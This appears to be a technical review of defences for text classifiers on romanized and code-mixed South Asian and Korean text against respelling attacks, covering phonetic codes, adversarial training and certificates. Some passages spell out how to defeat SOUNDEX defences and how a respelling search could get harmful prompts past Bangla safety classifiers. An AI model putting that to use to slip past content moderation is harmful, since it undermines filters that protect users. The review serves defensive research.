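All four extended versions appear to defend well in the transfer test, where continued pretraining alone beats the plain model by nearly 20 points. Under direct attack, that lead shrinks to 3 points, because continued pretraining had mostly moved the weak points to different words, which a new search found. SAMLM did almost as well under direct attack as in the transfer test.

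The next table shows the share of correct labels that each version lost under direct attack. The percentages are recalculated from the accuracies before and after the attack, because some of the published ones are wrong. For PhoneMLM on BERT sentiment, the paper reports a drop of 24.87%, which is the difference in percentage points. The paper's own formula gives 36.2%. This error makes PhoneMLM look almost as robust as SMLM. For plain mBERT, the paper reports 52.66% because it divides by the accuracy after the attack, and the correct figure is 34.5%. This error makes continued pretraining look very helpful for mBERT, when it made little difference.

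| Model and task | Plain | Continued pretraining | PhoneMLM | SMLM | SAMLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Hindi-English sentiment | 44% | 40% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| BERT, Hindi-English offensive language | 42% | 39% | 39% | 22% | 25% |
| RoBERTa, Hindi-English sentiment | 41% | 40% | 36% | 26% | 22% |
| RoBERTa, Hindi-English offensive language | 34% | 32% | 33% | 21% | 29% |
| mBERT, Hindi-English sentiment | 34% | 33% | 36% | 21% | 13% |
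| BERT, Punjabi-English sentiment | 63% | 45% | 47% | 42% | 25% |

SOUNDEX codes reduced the loss in every row, but the 11% is the best result in the table and shouldn't be taken as typical of the method. SAMLM did better than SMLM on sentiment and worse on offensive language, which suggests that keeping each code beside its word doesn't always help. With 478 tweets, the offensive-language difference for BERT is small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference for RoBERTa is larger, with accuracies after the attack of 67.40% for SMLM and 60.04% for SAMLM.

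PhoneMLM's weak results suggest that information about sound isn't enough by itself. SOUNDEX probably works better here because it is much cruder than a phonetic transcription. It discards the vowels, which attackers change most easily, so more respellings leave a word's code unchanged.

Another experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned SAMLM on the codes alone, it classified 63.46% of the unaltered sentiment posts correctly. That is only 7 points below its accuracy with both words and codes, and about the same as the 62.50% it scored with both under attack. The model may be relying on the codes once the attack has damaged the words. The researchers didn't attack the codes-only version. Doing so would have given an informative comparison, because no respelling that preserves the codes could affect that version.

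Several things about the setup favour the defence. The extra pretraining text includes the two datasets used for testing, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers removed the test messages. This could inflate the defence's lead over the plain model, but not over continued pretraining, which used the same text. The attack also changed about half the words in a typical message, so the results don't cover subtle respellings. Its search was narrow and didn't specifically try to change the codes. In Carlini and colleagues' terms, it is a direct attack but not an adaptive one.

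The gain on unaltered text is smaller. SAMLM improved BERT's sentiment accuracy on unaltered Hindi-English text by 2.5 points over the plain model and 1.7 points over continued pretraining. Adding a code to every word at least doubles the length of the input.

### Where SOUNDEX fails

An adaptive attacker would start with the first letter, which SOUNDEX keeps as it is. Changing it always changes the code, even if the word sounds the same:

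| Spellings | Codes | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "bhalo", "valo" (Bengali, "good") | B400, V400 | Same word, different first letter |
| "jaruri", "zaruri" (Hindi, "necessary") | J660, Z660 | Same word, different first letter |
| "wait", "w8" | W300, W000 | SOUNDEX ignores digits |
| "challenge", "challage" | C452, C420 | A missing *n* changes the code |
| "yar" (Hindi, "friend"), "year" | Y600, Y600 | Different words, same code |
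| "nahi" ("not"), "naya" ("new"), both Hindi | N000, N000 | Different words, same code |

An attack could use the existing search to swap letter pairs such as *bh* and *v*, *j* and *z*, or *k* and *q* at the start of words. Each swap would change the word's SOUNDEX code, and a reader would hardly notice the first two, which are ordinary variants. This attack would show how much of SAMLM's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing about SOUNDEX. SAMLM would still receive the word itself as input, so its accuracy might not fall all the way to that of plain BERT.

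The paper lists "challenge" and "challage" as sharing the code C420, but the standard rules give them different codes, so if SAMLM recognized the misspelling, it must have relied on something else. The paper also reports a failure involving "W8", in which SMLM and SAMLM both labelled "W8 is ovr" ("the wait is over") positive instead of neutral.

Short words collide most often because they have few consonants to encode. "Nahi" and "naya" are both common, and which one appears can decide a message's sentiment. The surrounding words usually make clear which one the writer meant. The model also receives the spelling, but the attacker is trying to make that spelling unfamiliar.

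SOUNDEX can't encode native script, so the words in Bengali script in the Bengali-English aggression dataset have no code. On unaltered text, BERT's accuracy was 70.75% with continued pretraining, 75.89% with SMLM and 70.98% with SAMLM. The researchers think the missing codes break up SAMLM's regular alternation of words and codes. They didn't attack these models, so the evidence that sound codes protect against respelling covers only Hindi-English and Punjabi-English.

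A better phonetic code for romanized South Asian text might treat *bh* and *v* as equivalent, read digits as sounds, and give शादी and "shaadi" the same code. It would need separate rules for each language, as the attack dictionaries do. If the defender and attacker used the same list of interchangeable letters, the defence would look perfect in tests but still fail on spellings the list doesn't cover.

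### A Korean attack and defence

Korean, which has its own alphabet and standard spelling, offers a comparison. In *PHISH in MESH*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) respelled comments from two datasets of hateful and offensive language. Each written Korean syllable is a block of two or more letters, and their attack replaces one or two letters in each selected block with similar-sounding letters. It selects the blocks and replacements largely at random, without using the classifier, so it measures average-case performance.

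Their defence, like PhoneMLM, gives the model a phonetic transcription, but it feeds the transcription in through a separate route. In each layer of the transformer, the query vectors come from the text and the key and value vectors come from the transcription, an arrangement called cross-attention. One version adds this step after ordinary self-attention (seq-MESH), and the other replaces self-attention with it (dir-MESH). The researchers trained all the models on unaltered comments, ten times each. These are the average F1 scores before and after the attack changed two letters in 30% of the blocks that it could alter:

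| Model | Dataset | Base model | dir-MESH | seq-MESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | KoLD | 75.1 → 56.6 | 75.9 → 68.9 | 79.5 → 70.9 |
| BERT | K-HATERS | 73.8 → 66.3 | 74.2 → 67.6 | 78.9 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | KoLD | 72.6 → 41.6 | 75.9 → 69.6 | 75.9 → 69.3 |
| RoBERTa | K-HATERS | 65.0 → 31.5 | 74.4 → 67.3 | 74.6 → 67.7 |
| KCBERT | KoLD | 77.5 → 69.2 | 77.7 → 72.4 | 81.4 → 72.7 |
| KCBERT | K-HATERS | 76.2 → 70.6 | 76.6 → 71.1 | 80.8 → 71.6 |

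Both defences have a higher F1 than the base model after the attack in every row, but some of that advantage existed before the attack. On K-HATERS, seq-MESH lost 9.3 points with BERT and 9.2 with KCBERT, more than the base models did (7.5 and 5.6), and finished ahead only because it started about 5 points higher. Seq-MESH also adds attention layers, and the researchers didn't test a model with the same layers but no phonetic input, so the extra capacity may account for some of the gain. Dir-MESH is a cleaner test because it replaces layers instead of adding them. It reduced the drop in all six comparisons, though by only 0.1 points for KCBERT on K-HATERS.

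KCBERT, whose pretraining text includes online comments, withstood the attack best without any defence. Kim and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text already contained such respellings. They also point to the tokenizer, because many altered syllable blocks aren't in its vocabulary and are replaced with an "unknown" token, which loses the syllable. On K-HATERS, the attack raised BERT's average rate of unknown tokens from 0.4 to 17.9. Romanized Hindi rarely causes this problem, because a subword tokenizer can almost always split a strange spelling into shorter pieces or single letters. A phonetic transcription may therefore help more in Korean, where it restores syllables that would otherwise be lost. This may partly explain why PhoneMLM did so little for Hindi-English, though its test was also harder because the attack searched against the model itself.

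### Characters, bytes and pixels

A model can also do without subword pieces. Character models, such as Google's CANINE (2021), read one letter at a time. Byte models, such as Google's ByT5 (2021), read the numbers that computers use to store text, one for each Latin letter. For either kind, changing "likhna" to "likna" removes only one of six units, whereas a subword tokenizer may replace most of the word's pieces.

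Reading bytes instead of subword pieces makes the input longer. "Kaam k point of view say you know" has 33 bytes, against perhaps ten subword pieces. Attention compares every unit with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the length, and here it would be about eleven times as much. CANINE reduces this by merging neighbouring characters before most of its layers. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta introduced in 2024, groups bytes into units that are longer where the next byte is easier to predict. Romanized Hindi spelling is hard to predict, so the text would probably be split into short units and need more computation than English.

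Reading characters isn't enough to make a classifier robust, because it still has to learn that two strings mean the same thing. The character-level network in *AdvCodeMix* was less robust than mBERT in both language pairs. Characters can also be harder to learn from on unaltered text. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* tested older sentiment classifiers on Hindi-English, and a network that built up word parts from characters was 69.7% accurate, compared with 59.8% for one that used characters alone. The character-level networks in both papers were small and had no pretraining, so a large pretrained character or byte model could do much better.

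Pixel models read text as an image. PIXEL, from 2022, draws each sentence as a strip of small squares, hides some of them and learns to fill them in. It has no vocabulary, so it can process any script. In its developers' tests, it was more robust than BERT to spelling attacks in English and to code-switched text, but somewhat weaker on ordinary Latin-script text. PIXEL-M4, a 2025 successor, was also pretrained on Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese.

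Pixel input helps most against attacks that replace a letter with a look-alike, because the picture hardly changes. It helps less against phonetic respelling, since "bhalo" and "valo" sound similar but look different, and dropping the *h* from "likhna" shifts the rest of the line to the left. It also doesn't connect शादी with its romanised form, "shaadi". No well-known study tests any of these pretrained character, byte or pixel models under direct attack on Hindi-English or Bengali-English classification. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because the *AdvCodeMix* search needs only the classifier's output probabilities and works the same way whether the model reads characters, bytes or pixels.

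## Defences that change how the model is trained

A defender can also leave the messages alone and change how the classifier learns. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier, adds the altered messages to the training data with their correct labels, and trains it again:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled messages.
2. Attack the current classifier on those same messages.
3. Train it on the altered versions, keeping the original labels.
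4. Repeat, because the retrained classifier has new weak points.

The loop approximates this objective:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x'), y_i)$$

$\theta$ is the classifier's weights. As before, $B(x_i)$ is the set of altered versions that the rules allow, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attack searches for the most damaging version of each message (the inner maximum), and training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss on those versions (the outer minimum). No attack can try every version, so the classifier learns to resist only the versions the search finds.

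Random augmentation replaces the maximum loss with an average over randomly chosen versions of the text. "Ye jaruri hai" has 64 romanized spellings. If training makes ten passes over the data and picks one spelling at random each time, any particular spelling has only about a 15% chance of appearing at least once. If a search finds the damaging spelling, training can include it in every pass.

### What each costs when labels are scarce

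Random respelling takes almost no computation. A search like the one in *AdvCodeMix* needs up to 37 queries for a 12-word message, or about 500,000 for one round over its 13,845 Hindi-English training messages. At the speeds Das and colleagues reported, a round would take one to eight hours. That is practical for a small classifier, though the total time grows with each round.

The shortage of labels is harder to fix. Ten respellings of each of 3,000 messages make 30,000 training items, but they still cover only the topics and opinions in the original 3,000. Copying the labels can also introduce errors. If a program changes "acha hai" ("it's good") to "acha nai" ("not good") and keeps the label "positive", the classifier trains on a wrong label. This is more likely with adversarial training than with random augmentation, because adversarial training looks for changes that alter the classifier's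 answer, and a good classifier changes its answer when the meaning is reversed. Someone who reads both languages therefore has to check the permitted changes.

Kim and colleagues warn that training on one kind of change may make a model overfit to it. However, *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (2021) reports that, for BERT models that interpret requests, training on one kind of noise helped against some others. Combining several kinds improved intent classification by 10.8% on average, but abbreviations, synonyms and paraphrases remained difficult. Abbreviations are a particular concern because they are common in romanized Hindi.

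For code-mixed text, *Synthetic Data Generation and Joint Learning for Robust Code-Mixed Translation* (2024) reports large gains from training on clean and artificially noisy sentences together. The paper covers translation into English, including from Bengali-English, so its results support augmentation in general but do not show how a classifier would withstand an attack.

### A cheaper scheme for code-mixed text

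Tan and Joty wanted the benefit of adversarial training without attacking every training example. They counted how often each language appeared in their successful attacks on XLM-R base. For each English training sentence, they picked two languages with probabilities proportional to these counts, translated the sentence into both, aligned the translations with the original, and swapped each phrase for a translation with probability 0.5. They made nine altered copies of each example this way. One pass over the original examples and their copies takes as many steps as ten passes over the originals alone, so training took no more computation than before, although translation and alignment added some.

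Despite its name, code-mixed adversarial training does not search for the worst-case version of a training sentence. It is closer to random augmentation, with the mix of languages taken from an attack.

The task was again XNLI, which involves deciding how two sentences relate. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Old attacks" are the Bumblebee examples built against the original model. The other attacks use examples found by searching against each model directly.

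| Training | No attack | Old attacks | New attack, all 15 languages | New attack, Hindi and Urdu | New attack, Filipino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 29.12 | 36.96 |
| English and whole translations | 77.25 | 29.44 | 7.04 | 40.63 | 44.37 |
| Language-hiding network | 51.86 | 33.45 | 6.54 | 17.52 | 12.05 |
| Code-mixed training | 77.10 | 50.21 | 12.63 | 48.20 | 49.14 |

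Code-mixed training appears to raise accuracy by 47 points against attacks generated before the training, but by only 9 points when the attack searches again with all the languages. The gain is larger when the attacker has fewer languages, at 19 points with Hindi and Urdu. Training on whole translations accounts for more than half of those 19 points, and mixing the translations into the English sentences adds another 7.6. Code-mixed training also helps against attacks using Filipino, which was not included in this training. Accuracy without an attack stays level with the translation baseline.

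The language-hiding network method trains the model to produce vectors from which a second network can't identify the language. It does far better than English-only training on the old attacks but much worse on a new attack with Hindi and Urdu, which shows that results on the old attacks can be misleading.

The scheme is promising but untested for a Hindi-English sentiment classifier. It started from about 392,000 labelled English pairs, over a hundred times the size of many code-mixed datasets. Some of the gain may be specific to comparing two sentences, since mixing languages stops the model from relying on words the two sentences share. Tan and Joty do not report attacking the retrained model with romanized Hindi, although romanization had made the original attack stronger.

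### Adversarial training for Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to Bangla sentiment classifiers. They used four datasets of 1,957 to 35,266 texts and five models: BanglaBERT, BanglishBERT (a related model for Bangla and English), XLM-R, MuRIL and IndicBERTv2.

Two of their five attacks rewrite the whole sentence, one by paraphrasing it and the other by translating it into English and back. The other three replace words. They are a word-swap attack of their own, TextFooler, and BAE, which hides a word and lets BERT suggest replacements. The researchers trained the models on paraphrased texts, on back-translated texts, or on what they call the union of all attack families. This table gives the percentage of originally correct labels that each attack still changed after training, averaged over the models and datasets:

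| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 |
| Word swap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 |
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |

The abstract's 54.2% for BAE is the average of the last row. It measures how often the attack still succeeds after the defence, not how vulnerable ordinary Bangla classifiers are.

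Ahmed and colleagues had not yet run the same attacks on undefended versions of the models, so the study doesn't measure how much adversarial training helped. Training on everything did at least as well as the narrower options in every row of results, but the gains were modest (0 to 4.5 points) and came from a single training run. The only undefended figures come from a separate test of one BanglaBERT model, where paraphrasing changed about 13% of labels. After adversarial training, Ahmed and colleagues' BanglaBERT models lost 16.3% to the same kind of attack. This comparison gives no sign that the defence worked, but it doesn't prove that it failed, because the models and data differ.

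Models trained only on paraphrases or back-translations were tested against TextFooler and BAE, which were absent from their training data, and BAE still succeeded more than half the time. Without results for undefended models, it is impossible to tell whether training on other attacks gave any protection. It is also unclear whether "all attack families" includes TextFooler and BAE. If it does, BAE succeeded 51.7% of the time against models trained to resist it.

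MuRIL withstood the attacks best. The BAE attack changed 40.2% of MuRIL's correct labels, compared with 64.2% of BanglishBERT's, and MuRIL also did better against TextFooler, paraphrases and back-translations. Ahmed and colleagues credit its broader subword vocabulary, but the models also differ in pretraining data and method. The advantage may not extend to spelling changes. When Ghosh and colleagues swapped similar-sounding letters in native-script text, MuRIL lost 78% of its correct labels, the largest share among the four models they tested.

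All five attacks target words or sentences rather than letters, and the researchers leave romanized Bangla to future work. They relied on an automatic similarity threshold to preserve meaning, but one of their own examples of a successful paraphrase changes the sentence's meaning. The study is therefore weak evidence about defending code-mixed classifiers against respelling.

### One prompt in three written forms

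*BanglaShield* trains on prompts in Bangla script, romanized Bangla and code-mixed text. Its 10,245 Bangla prompts come from six sources, and each is labelled safe, offensive, harmful or severe. A language model romanized every prompt. For the code-mixed version, a program replaced about 40% of the words with English (for 60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%). The other words stayed in Bangla script, so this version differs from the fully romanized Bangla-English that people often type.

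The team fine-tuned MuRIL, with 237 million parameters, on all three forms of 7,172 prompts and tested it on 2,049 others. They gave the same test to six large language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. These are the macro-F1 scores:

| System | Native script | Romanized | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL trained on all three forms | 87.8 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| Best language model for each form | 43.9 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
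| Average of six language models | 38.4 | 30.7 | 36.1 |

The trained encoder also labelled all three versions correctly for 81.7% of the prompts, compared with 34.5% to 45.9% for the language models. These figures would be the worst-case accuracies against an attacker who could only choose among the three versions.

Training the encoder on one form at a time shows where its stability comes from:

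| Tested on | Trained on native script | Trained on romanized | Trained on code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 87.2 | 44.7 | 81.2 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 80.2 | 42.9 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 34.6 | 85.9 |

MuRIL's pretraining text included transliterated material, but the model still needed romanized examples of the task to apply what it had learned in Bangla script to romanized prompts. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) found smaller gaps in Hindi-English sentiment analysis. Hing-mBERT trained on code-mixed text scored 0.724 on code-mixed text, 0.712 on English and 0.681 on Hindi. When trained on English instead, it scored 0.552, 0.750 and 0.610. More code-mixed pretraining may explain the smaller gaps, though the tasks and languages also differ.

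### How much the comparison with language models means

The encoder learned this label scheme from thousands of examples. The language models got only the four label names in their instructions, without definitions. This affects their scores because the team assigned labels by rule, from each source's own categories. For instance, every prompt in one source's "mental health" category counts as harmful. A language model that gives one of these prompts a different label loses points even if its answer is sensible.

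The encoder could also have learned to recognize which source a prompt came from. The next table compares accuracy on native-script prompts with the share of prompts that have their source's most common label.

| Source | Test prompts | Most common label | Trained encoder | Six language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaSafe | 682 | 42% | 78.3% | 36.4% |
| Product reviews | 576 | 100% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
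| XSafety | 520 | 54% | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| BanglaSafe | 108 | 81% | 84.3% | 9.0% |
| IndicSafe | 100 | 34% | 93.0% | 51.8% |
| MultiJail | 63 | 54% | 79.4% | 24.1% |

A program that only identified each text's source and gave that source's most common label would be right 63.4% of the time, more often than the best language model, which reached 52.4%. The encoder scored 88.9%, so it must have learned more than the sources and their most common labels. But its result on BanglaSafe, which the team presents as evidence that it recognizes harms specific to Bangladesh, is barely better than answering "severe" every time.

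The gap is still large on the simpler task of judging whether a prompt is safe. In native script, the encoder misclassified 0.7% of unsafe prompts as safe, compared with an average of 47.0% for the language models and 35.8% for the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5. Three existing moderation models misclassified between 30.3% and 57.3%. Romanizing the prompts roughly doubled this rate for two of them, PolyGuard and IndicGuard.

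The safe prompts are a weaker test. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are negative product reviews that a program turned into customer questions using fixed templates. These are easy for every system, so they don't explain the encoder's lead, but they can make false alarms seem rarer. The encoder's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 17 safe prompts in native script. None was a product review, so it flagged about 14% of the other 122. The same calculation gives roughly 4% for the language models. A service that used the encoder might block many more harmless questions than its F1 of 98.1 for safe prompts suggests.

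The romanized results need similar caution. The same tool romanized the training and test prompts, so the test prompts followed spelling patterns the encoder had seen in training. People spell less predictably than the tool does. The team also didn't check the generated text by hand, and in one code-mixed example the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English "for". The reported scores come from one training run, and the published intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

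The experiment is good evidence that including each written form in training makes a Bangla classifier more stable across those forms. It didn't test the encoder against a search attack, in which someone tries several romanized spellings and keeps the one that gets past the classifier. A more demanding test would use prompts that people had romanized themselves, leave one source out of training entirely, and then run a phonetic attack directly against the encoder.

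### Pretraining on clean and noisy pairs

Augmentation can also take place before the model learns a task, when no labels are needed. Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, collected sentences from before and after Wikipedia edits, along with learners' sentences and native speakers' corrections. They then continued a multilingual model's pretraining so that both versions of a sentence would get similar vectors. For a sentence $i$ and its partner $j$, the contrastive loss is essentially

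$$\ell(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(e_i, e_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(e_i, e_k)/\tau)}$$

where $e_i$ is the average of the sentence's token vectors, $k$ runs over the other sentences in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest ones. The loss falls when partners move together and unrelated sentences move apart. The model also continues to predict masked words in both versions, so that it doesn't forget its original training.

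On test sets with realistic errors, the method improved intent accuracy by 4.9% on one dataset and 4.1% on another, but improved accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another by only 0.7%. The two larger gains reflect a better model overall as well as robustness to errors. On the first intent dataset, the errors had lowered XLM-R's accuracy by only one point, from 90.68% to 89.65%, so most of the nearly five-point gain must come from the general improvement. On the sentence-pair task, the errors lowered XLM-R's accuracy by 2.3 points, and the method recovered less than a third of that.

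The tests include Hindi, but it is written in Devanagari, with errors in about 5% of words, and the tests do not search for the most damaging errors. Romanized Hindi has no comparable history of corrections to learn from. Groups of spelling variants from social media, such as "khubsurat" and "khbsurt", could supply the pairs instead. *A Switch-Point-Aware Contrastive Approach to Sentiment Analysis of Hinglish Code-Mixed Text* (Sahoo, 2026) applies contrastive learning to Hindi-English sentiment analysis, focusing on the points where the language changes.

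### Merging a general model with a code-mixed one

Continued pretraining on code-mixed text can make a model worse at the separate languages. Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging*, try to avoid this by adding only part of what the model learned. If $\theta$ contains the original weights and $\theta_{CM}$ the weights after continued pretraining, the merged model is

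$$\theta_{merged} = \theta + \lambda(\theta_{CM} - \theta)$$

The merged model is the original model at $\lambda = 0$ and the code-mixed one at $\lambda = 1$. The researchers chose $\lambda$ on validation data and then fine-tuned the merged model for the task. A variant called TIES drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down.

These are average F1 scores for XLM-R on unaltered Hindi-English text:

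| Dataset | Fine-tuning only | Continued pretraining first | Merging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUECoS sentiment | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SentiMix sentiment | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Facebook sentiment | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Merging beats plain fine-tuning by one to three points. Its claimed advantage of one to two points over continued pretraining is mostly absent from the averages, and its two-point lead on hate speech is close to the variation between runs.

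Sentiment models trained on Hindi-English were also tested on Tamil-English and Malayalam-English. With plain fine-tuning, XLM-R scored 0.61 on Tamil-English and 0.58 on Malayalam-English. Merging in the code-mixed changes lowered the scores slightly, to 0.59 and 0.57, while merging in changes learned from labelled English reviews gave the best results, 0.65 and 0.615. Labelled English data seems to have helped more here than unlabelled Hindi-English text.

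Kodali and colleagues tested no respellings or attacks, so these gains are in clean accuracy, and there is little reason to assume that robustness also improves. For most of the Hindi-English models in the experiments on sound codes, continued pretraining alone barely reduced the damage from a direct attack.

### Guarantees against a few edits

Every result so far depends on how hard someone attacked the model. A certificate instead proves that no change of a certain size can alter the label. For a message $x$ with correct label $y$, a certificate against $k$ character edits states that

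$$F(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d_{Lev}(x, x') \leq k$$

where $d_{Lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance. The share of test messages that are correct and have such a proof is the verified accuracy. It can't be higher than the worst-case accuracy, and accuracy after an attack can't be lower, so the true figure lies between the two.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtain the proof by limiting how fast a classifier's scores can change. Let $g(x)$ be the lead of the predicted label's score over the runner-up. If one edit can reduce the lead by at most $G$, the label is safe for at least

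$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{g(x)}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, apart from an exact tie. With a lead of 2.6 and $G = 1$, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6, while a third might change the label. The researchers compute $G$ by multiplying a limit for each layer, and they train the classifier to keep it small. One run of the model then gives the certificate, without trying any altered texts.

On AG-News, a dataset of English news items, character-level convolutional networks had a verified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Respelling "bhalo" as "valo" takes two edits, so even the two-edit guarantee covers only one such change per message. Earlier methods could certify transformers against synonym substitutions, but extending these edit-distance proofs to transformers remains future work.

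A certificate of robustness to any one-character edit would require "acha hai" ("is good") and "acha nai" ("not good") to get the same label. For romanized Hindi, a more useful guarantee would cover a list of respellings that speakers accept as equivalent.

*CERT-ED* (2024) counts edited words instead of letters, which suits respelling better because a respelled word counts once no matter how many letters change. It classifies many copies of a text, each with random words deleted, and takes a vote. If each word is deleted with probability $p$ and an attacker respells $k$ words, there is a probability $p^k$ that all the respelled words are deleted and the classifier receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The attack can therefore shift the expected share of votes by at most $1 - p^k$. Because the system estimates that share from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds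 with high probability, not certainty.

No well-known study has tested either kind of certificate on code-mixed text, and the second kind would be hard to use on short messages. With $p = 0.9$ and two respelled words, the vote can shift by up to 19 percentage points, so a label with more than 69% of the votes is safe. But deleting 90% of a 12-word message leaves the classifier with about one word.
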